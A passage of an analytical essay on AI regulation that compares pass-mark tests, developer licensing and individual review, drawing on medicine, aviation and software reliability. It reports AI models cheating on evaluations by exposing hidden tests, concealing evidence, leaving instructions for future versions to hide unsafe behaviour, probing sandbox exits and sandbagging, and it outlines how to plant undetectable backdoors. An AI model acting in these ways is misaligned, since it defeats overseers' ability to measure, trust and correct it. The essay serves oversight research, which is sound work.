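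The uncertainty has already affected at least one review. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable, because the evaluator couldn't tell whether good behaviour in the test meant that the model was safe or that it knew it was being watched.

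### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for the most dangerous systems, no test can reproduce the conditions that matter. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the "Before" period, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so people can test them and survive a failure. In the "After" period, a system could do these things if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second.

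They compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by putting him in pretend charge of a town. He may behave well while the townspeople can still throw him out, but that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to test how an AI would behave with real power by tricking it into believing it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system dim enough to be fooled, and that nobody needs to worry about such a system. Researchers might instead predict the AI's behavior from its internal states. But they would be relying on a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they couldn't test that theory in advance either.

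Their argument is strongest as a caution that passing a test with no opportunity to do great harm doesn't show how a model would behave if it had one. It is weaker as a claim that developers would get no useful warning, because companies release models every few months, and misaligned models might make clumsy attempts at harm well before they could succeed. OpenAI, for instance, caught its long-running model trying to leave its sandbox.

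Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that correcting visible misbehaviour may teach models to hide it. Developers would then need to tell a model that has improved from one that hides its misbehaviour more carefully, and so far nobody has a reliable way to do that. The argument is much weaker for a system whose failures people can detect and repair, such as the maintenance agent.

It also doesn't favour individual review. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine scientists who know only Newton's laws asking a regulator for permission to make an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, with the Earth's survival at stake. Their evidence would be excellent except for a small unexplained irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The regulator should refuse, because Newton's laws fail at such speeds, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real one would realise this. They conclude that humanity should stop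 trying to build superintelligence rather than review the designs more carefully.

### Three scores for one model

Even when a test covers the right subject, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

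Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

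| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure seems fair, because an agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either success or failure, but leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes exaggerates Sol's programming skill, though someone worried about an agent that gets results by any available means might care most about that figure.

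METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a threshold at 24 hours, for example, the usual scoring rule would have put Sol below it and the other two would have put Sol above it. The regulator could fix the scoring rule in advance, which would make the decision consistent and stop a developer from choosing the most convenient figure, but it wouldn't make the measurement any better.

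METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. METR was weighing several pieces of imperfect evidence, which is much closer to individual review than to applying a pass mark. OpenAI's right to approve the report before publication is also a reason for caution, although METR says the company's review didn't change its conclusions.

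METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A better score on a test of misbehaviour could therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how the developer had trained the model and what its internal records showed.

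### What a failed test shows

METR's evaluation measured Sol's skill poorly but produced good evidence that Sol would cheat. Tests are generally more informative when something goes wrong. A single working attack proves that a system can carry it out under the test's conditions, while a hundred failed attempts may mean only that the testers lacked the right idea.

Suppose 10% of designs are dangerous, and a test flags 30% of the dangerous ones but only 1 in 1,000 of the safe ones. If a design fails, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 97%. If it passes, the probability falls only to about 7%. Passing is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though failing is strong evidence of danger, because the test misses most dangerous designs but rarely flags safe ones.

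Testers still need to check a failure. Astra's success with a memorised flaw, for example, was weak evidence of its ability to find new ones. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers can read the record of a failure and rerun the task under different conditions to see whether the problem remains, but a clean result gives them no such event to investigate.

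Reviewers can learn more from a pass if they find out how often the test catches a danger they know is present. Researchers sometimes deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can study hidden objectives or deception. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one such model, which wrote its code differently when it believed it was being evaluated. If a safety test caught only three of ten such models, a pass should carry little weight. A pass would mean considerably more if the test caught all ten, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought to train.

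## Whether a developer's skill predicts the safety of its designs

An entry requirement that assesses developers instead of their products avoids some of the doubts about testing, but it makes AI safer only if the developers who pass go on to produce safer designs than those who fail. The closest thing so far to a direct trial of that idea comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to know whether it could appraise a company once and then look less closely at everything the company made.

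### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA reviews medical devices under a 1976 law that suits hardware better than frequently updated software. In 2017 the agency began a pilot with nine companies that make medical software. The plan was for a company with a strong record and good methods to eventually get a shorter review of each product, or perhaps no review of its low-risk ones. The pilot couldn't easily grow because US law makes it difficult for an agency to ask ten or more companies the same questions.

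FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that the appraisers began with site visits of three or four days and later did more of the work remotely. They looked at 12 aspects of each company, including its leadership, staff, risk management and testing. From these visits and other sources, the agency collected 250 indicators and metrics, such as the number of defects and complaints and how often a company had to withdraw a new version. According to FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), appraisers learned more from evidence that a company's methods worked over time than from its written procedures alone.

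The agency then ran mock reviews in which material from the appraisal replaced some of the usual documents about the software, and compared the results with those of ordinary reviews. Real approvals still depended on the ordinary review. The mock reviewers differed in which of the missing documents they needed to reach a comparable result. They also found brief summaries of an appraisal of little use because these raised more questions than they answered. The FDA concluded that a reviewer should get either just a statement that the company was precertified, with no further checking, or a detailed report to study alongside the device.

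The agency found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. Some moderate-risk devices might not need them, but the agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

A company might test its code thoroughly and answer every complaint within a day, yet sell a heart monitor that misses irregular rhythms in older patients. A reviewer has to look at that monitor's clinical data to discover the fault. Similarly, an appraisal of an AI company could show that its staff respond to alarms at night, but not whether a particular agent can do harm without setting off an alarm.

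The pilot was too limited to settle the question. Few devices qualified, and the FDA could not legally require companies to provide extra information. It also chose not to fix its criteria in advance, so the first appraisals were too vague to support decisions. More importantly, the agency assumed that good methods lead to safe software. Testing that assumption directly would have meant appraising many companies, good and bad, and counting how often their products harmed patients.

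Despite these problems, the agency thought that robust appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones focus on what an appraisal can't reveal. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) points out that such a system might put new companies at a disadvantage, because established companies have much more data to show an appraiser.

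### What a certificate measures

A gate could still be useful if developers differ greatly in skill and the gate measures the right kind of skill. Research on teachers suggests that people can differ greatly in skill without the gate measuring the right kind. New York City hired more than 50,000 teachers between 1999 and 2005, and about a third of them had no teaching certificate. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared the progress of these teachers' pupils, allowing for differences such as earlier test scores and family income.

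In mathematics, pupils of certified and uncertified teachers did equally well, but teachers with the same certificate differed widely in their results. Pupils of the best quarter of elementary school mathematics teachers gained 0.33 standard deviations more than pupils of the worst quarter, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. That is almost ten times as large as any difference between types of certificate. A teacher's results in the first two years predicted later results better than the certificate did. Test scores capture only part of good teaching, and Kane and colleagues couldn't assign teachers to classes at random, but screening teachers by certificate would have missed most of the variation in skill.

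Stricter licensing doesn't necessarily help. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes*, examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits, who had lived in states with different rules for dentists. NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* reports that the strictest states passed fewer than 80% of candidates and limited how dentists licensed elsewhere could move in, while the most lenient passed over 90%. In the working-paper version, Kleiner and Kudrle found that tougher licensing raised prices without improving dental health. Because all these states required some kind of licence, the result is evidence only against making licensing stricter.

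The wider evidence on licensing is just as uncertain. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 licensing studies. Three found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and the rest were unclear, mixed or neutral. Both organisations generally favour lighter regulation, but results this mixed would be hard to read as strong support for licensing.

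A qualification, such as a doctor's certificate, can measure something real without predicting the outcome that matters most. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study in which Chen and others examined the charts of 101,251 heart attack patients. Doctors with a specialist certificate were more likely to follow recommended practice, such as giving aspirin, but their patients were no more likely to survive. But Norcini and others found that certified doctors' heart attack patients survived more often.

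The best evidence that skill predicts safety comes from surgery. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study by Birkmeyer in which 20 American surgeons each submitted a video of one stomach operation, and at least ten other surgeons rated each video. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* gives the study's results for 10,343 patients. The highest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 5.2% of operations, compared with 14.5% for the lowest-rated quarter.

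Each quarter contained only about five surgeons, so the exact figures could easily have been different. Still, the result suggests that skill can predict safety if examiners watch people do the work in question. A surgeon repeats much the same operation many times, so a video of one operation is good evidence about how the next will go. AI developers, however, keep changing what they build. The nearest equivalent to the video would be a close study of a company's last design. That study would itself be an individual review, and it would be less informative the more the next design differed from the last.

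Medical research also offers a reason to license companies instead of engineers. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* attributes 12% of the variation in hospital patients' risk of death to the hospital and only 5% to the doctor. Most of the variation came from other sources, presumably how ill the patients were. If AI development is at all similar, how a company organises its work matters more than which engineers hold a licence, and the particular design may matter more than either.

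### Experts who make the same mistakes

Screening developers for skill may exclude the least competent and still admit people who all make the same mistakes. A software experiment in the 1980s showed how this can happen. Engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable through *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification. The programs all run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

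In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

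The calculation starts from each program's own failure rate, *p₁* to *p₂₇*. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)*

The chance that exactly one program fails, *P₁*, is the sum of the chances that each of the 27 fails while the others succeed. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more should have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

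The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the programmers hadn't copied from one another. Four people compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Experience did little to prevent shared faults. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's.

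Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that the student programmers had used a casual process on a small problem, and that 200 trial cases were too few. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the experiment's programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures weren't independent. Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote, so their reply isn't a neutral account. But they found no sign that the critics' main experiment had tested for independence, a serious gap in the critics' case.

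Neither side had shown that separate programs are useless. In the students' experiment, a vote among three programs cut the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely high reliability that aircraft need.

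Skill clearly mattered, since one program produced 9,656 of the 18,962 published failures, and excluding its author would have halved the average failure rate. Another program failed on only 97 of a million inputs, so its author would have passed any sensible gate, but on 94 of those inputs a program from the other university failed too. Even the worst program was hard to exclude, because a program with its failure rate has about a 1 in 7 chance of passing 200 random trials.

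### When a regulator trusts an expert company

Boeing had been building airliners for decades when it developed the 737 MAX. The FAA lets employees of approved manufacturers check much of their company's work on the agency's behalf, and it relied heavily on Boeing's employees to check the MAX.

The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. Boeing still rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The rating mattered because FAA rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346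 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A reviewer who studied MCAS closely could have asked what would happen if the sensor gave a wrong reading and the pilots were slow to understand why, a question that an appraisal of Boeing's general competence would not have raised.

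Commercial pressure also played a part. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX with little new training, so it had a reason to play down the new function. Requiring developers to prove their skill does not remove such pressure, and an expert company may be especially good at presenting a weak assumption convincingly. However, the FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades while flying became very safe, so the MAX is poor evidence that delegation usually fails. It does show how badly things can go when trust in the company replaces review by someone who understands the design.

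### AI companies that any gate would admit

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would meet almost any requirement that allowed anyone to build frontier AI. They have the money, the computing power and many of the field's leading researchers.

Developers' skill hasn't prevented serious problems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its long-running model looked for ways out of the sandbox, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal evidence. OpenAI also accidentally graded models' reasoning, which was an ordinary staff and systems error rather than a failure of a particular model.

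Evidence about the other three companies comes mainly from METR's finding that all four companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. This is weaker evidence of failure than the events at OpenAI, because METR was judging what agents might do rather than recording an attack. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a regulator could admit these four companies and then stop examining what they build.

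These cases show that skill isn't sufficient for safety, but they don't show that it is useless. All four companies are highly skilled, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of skill. Leading companies also build the most capable models and use them heavily, which creates more opportunities for things to go wrong. OpenAI noticed several of its own problems, and a less competent company might have missed the same problems or not disclosed them.

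### What remains after a good gate

Even very effective screening of the companies allowed to build AI leaves a risk that grows with the number of designs. Suppose 10% of designs would be dangerous if anyone could build them, and screening cuts this to 2%. If the approved companies produce 50 designs, and each is dangerous independently of the others, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

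| Arrangement | Designs that are dangerous | Average number among 50 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| Gate | 2% | 1 | 64% |
| Gate, then a review that catches 80% of dangerous designs | 0.4% | 0.2 | 18% |

The gate prevents four out of five dangerous designs, which would make it well worth having if each one did limited damage. But if a single dangerous design could kill thousands of people, a 64% chance of at least one would be unacceptable. For the gate alone to bring that chance below 5%, only about 0.1% of the admitted companies' designs could be dangerous. No licensing study provides evidence that examiners could select companies anywhere near that well.

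The calculation changes if companies make the same mistakes. In the most extreme case, either all 50 designs share a fault or none of them has it. The chance of at least one dangerous design then falls to 2%, but if there is one, all 50 are dangerous. The average number of dangerous designs is still one. Regulators might consider shared faults worse than independent ones, because a fault in every company's products leaves no safe alternative.

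### When AI systems do the designing

A regulator that uses a gate examines people and organisations on the assumption that they will do the designing. But AI agents now write a good deal of software, so the regulator also needs to know how skilled the AI is and whether it makes similar mistakes to other AI systems.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models from several companies to write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases.

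| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on average, though the students' specification has been public for decades and the models may have seen solutions to it. Their failures were also far from independent. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages that Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle through all three, which is too large when the points form a wide, flat triangle.

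Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which produced over half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. As with the students, removing the weakest builder helped a lot but left the faults that good builders shared.

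Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

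Choosing the best models may make shared mistakes more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and warns that this could make using one AI to check another less effective. The evidence comes from test questions and short programs, so it may not carry over to the design of whole AI systems. If it does, a licensing requirement that led every licensed company to use the same few leading models would select for skill but reduce variety.

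AI designers would also make licensed and unlicensed companies harder to tell apart. A small company could rent the model that a leading company uses and gain much of the same design skill without the same security or experienced managers. A licensed company's ability could change whenever it switched models. A regulator could require a new appraisal after each switch, but companies switch often, and the most important part of the appraisal would be determining whether the new model designs safely. That would require someone to examine an AI design individually.

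Some of what a gate examines would still matter. Inspectors could check who approves an AI's proposals, whether those people understand them, and whether they have time to refuse. They could also look for checks that are less independent than they seem. If the maintenance company had one model write both its coding agent and the monitor, the two might miss the same problems, even if every engineer was well qualified. An inspector could discover the overlap by asking which model wrote each part, but would need to examine the design itself to find out whether it was dangerous.

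## Whether reviewers can see enough to judge

A reviewer can find a dangerous fault in an AI design only if they are allowed to see the evidence and can recognise it. Developers still decide most of what outside reviewers see, so the case for individual review depends partly on the terms of access.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which Apollo Research helped to write, describes what an auditor can do with different amounts of access. An auditor with *black-box* access can only send requests to a system and read the answers. *White-box* access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between a model's units as it runs) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the result. *Outside-the-box* access covers how the developer built and uses the system, including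 its training data, code, documents and internal test results. Newer agreements also set terms for talking to staff.

| What a reviewer can see | What it makes possible | Example with the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Measuring how often known failures happen | Send the monitor harmful edits and count how many it blocks |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Systematic searches for inputs that cause failures; retraining to bring out hidden skills | Search for wording that gets a harmful edit past the monitor |
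| Training data, code and records | Checking what training rewarded and how earlier versions behaved | Find out whether the coding agent earned rewards for fooling the monitor |
| Staff | Learning which records matter and what nobody wrote down | Ask which alarms the engineers usually ignore |

Gradients improve a search because a reviewer no longer has to guess which wording will lower the monitor's suspicion score. A program can calculate which change to an edit's wording would lower the score most, make that change and repeat. If this search fails, the reviewer has better evidence that the monitor is hard to fool than if a few people had tried by hand and failed.

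Apollo Research (2026) gives evaluation awareness as another reason for white-box access. It is a good reason, but access doesn't make a model's internals any easier to interpret.

Training records can show behaviour that left no obvious trace in the finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer with the training records could read those instructions, but without them would have to rely on a test provoking something similar in the released model.

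An outside reviewer's staff matter because, as Apollo Research concedes, developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But Apollo argues that evaluators who work with several developers can build expertise in detecting deception that no single developer needs for its products.

Developers have reason to limit access, since leaked weights or training methods could help a competitor or a criminal. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model to answer them. One compromise is to use an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works on the developer's premises and equipment with access close to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September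 2026) recommends that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture (how a model's parts are arranged). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

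UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because banks don't choose their inspectors. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic's choice of its own evaluators puts their independence in doubt.

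METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

In an earlier project, separate from the embedded scheme, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted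 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the missing details would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

His reason is plausible, but it means readers must trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. They are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's word. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR reached that view after reading a private version of the risk report and other internal data that the public couldn't see.

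Reviewers may be able to read a private report without being able to check it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, but METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith. Evaluators who can search the records themselves depend less on that assumption, which is probably the main benefit of embedding them in the company.

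### Four agreements at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would begin the work, on terms that differ a good deal between them.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months, with selected models, code, training data and records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
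| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Partly trained models and the run's records, including those of its monitors | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and safety-case documents | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
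| Goodfire | Study model internals to monitor and correct training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms protect the assessors' independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

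In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce similarly promises to report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce for the assessment.

Critics doubt that all this delivers what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet,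 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may talk only to staff on a list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. He thinks they may satisfy the weaker commitments in the White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed in September.

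How much access a reviewer needs also depends on the question. A reviewer who sees only selected tests can find mistakes in those tests but can't tell what the developer left out. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review its method for testing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it was about to publish. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to check a set of questions about laboratory procedures more carefully. An earlier version of that set had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. Limited access was enough here because the problem was in the material METR reviewed.

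An accurate finding must also reach someone who will act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a training run.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Reviewers with good access might still miss a flaw. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting flaws and asking people who don't know what they are to look for them.

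In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, programs often used to score an AI model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it knew only from the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

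Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send requests and read the answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into patterns that researchers can try to label.

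This evidence for deeper access is encouraging but limited. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All the teams examined the same model and knew that it might be hiding something. The training data also included documents about the biases the model exploited. OpenAI's engineers had no such document to find when they wrongly assumed that their long-running model would give up when it reached the limits of its sandbox.

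A harder exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, had a less encouraging result. One team retrained five models so that some would deliberately do badly on tests under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably, even with access to model internals. Outputs were little help because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well.

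Retraining was more useful. After training on a single correct demonstration, the underperforming models consistently recovered their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know what a model can do, because they need only the score after retraining.

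*AuditBench* (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly didn't reveal these behaviours. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools and measured how often it found the behaviour. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for studying internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did little to improve the agent's results.

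That seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which the team with only black-box access failed. But the successful teams had training data as well as weights, and the data may have mattered most. *AuditBench* also found that hidden behaviours were easier to expose when models had learned them from invented documents rather than demonstrations. The hidden objective in the earlier experiment came largely from invented documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to find. A reviewer who can negotiate for only one kind of deeper access should probably ask for training records rather than weights.

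### Flaws that no practical test can find

Some planted flaws would defeat reviewers however clever their tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied *backdoors*, which make a model behave normally unless an input contains a secret signal. Suppose a bank hires a dishonest contractor to build a model that decides on loans. The contractor could proceed as follows:

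1. Train an ordinary model that makes good decisions.
2. Create a digital signature scheme, in which only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature but anyone can check one.
3. Add a step that treats minor details of each application, such as the last digits of some amounts, as a message and its signature.
4. Approve the loan if the signature is valid, and otherwise let the ordinary model decide.

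The contractor can now sell approvals to anyone who alters a few digits in their application. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the two models treat differently, and cryptographers believe that would take impossibly long. For example, if each guess had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years on average.

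Someone who read the code would notice the extra step. The researchers therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from a reviewer who has the weights and the training data. It works in a simple kind of model that first transforms each input using fixed random numbers and then learns only how to combine the results. The contractor draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution that contains a secret pattern. Detecting the alteration would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers also believe is too hard to solve.

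Both results assume a skilled, malicious builder, and both rely on widely trusted but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers to solve. The proof that a backdoor can survive inspection of the weights covers particular simple models, not today's large language models. It also assumes that the builder controls the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who supplied those numbers and watched the training could prevent this kind of backdoor, even though they could not detect it by inspecting the finished model.

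The backdoor is undetectable because someone designed it around a secret key, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary flaws are hidden in the same way. An accidental flaw that matters in normal use will by definition appear on some normal inputs, though perhaps rarely. A model that behaves well until it has a real chance to do harm falls between the two, because no secret key protects it but tests may never give it that chance. The theorem limits standard tests and individual review equally, so defenders of one can't use it against the other.

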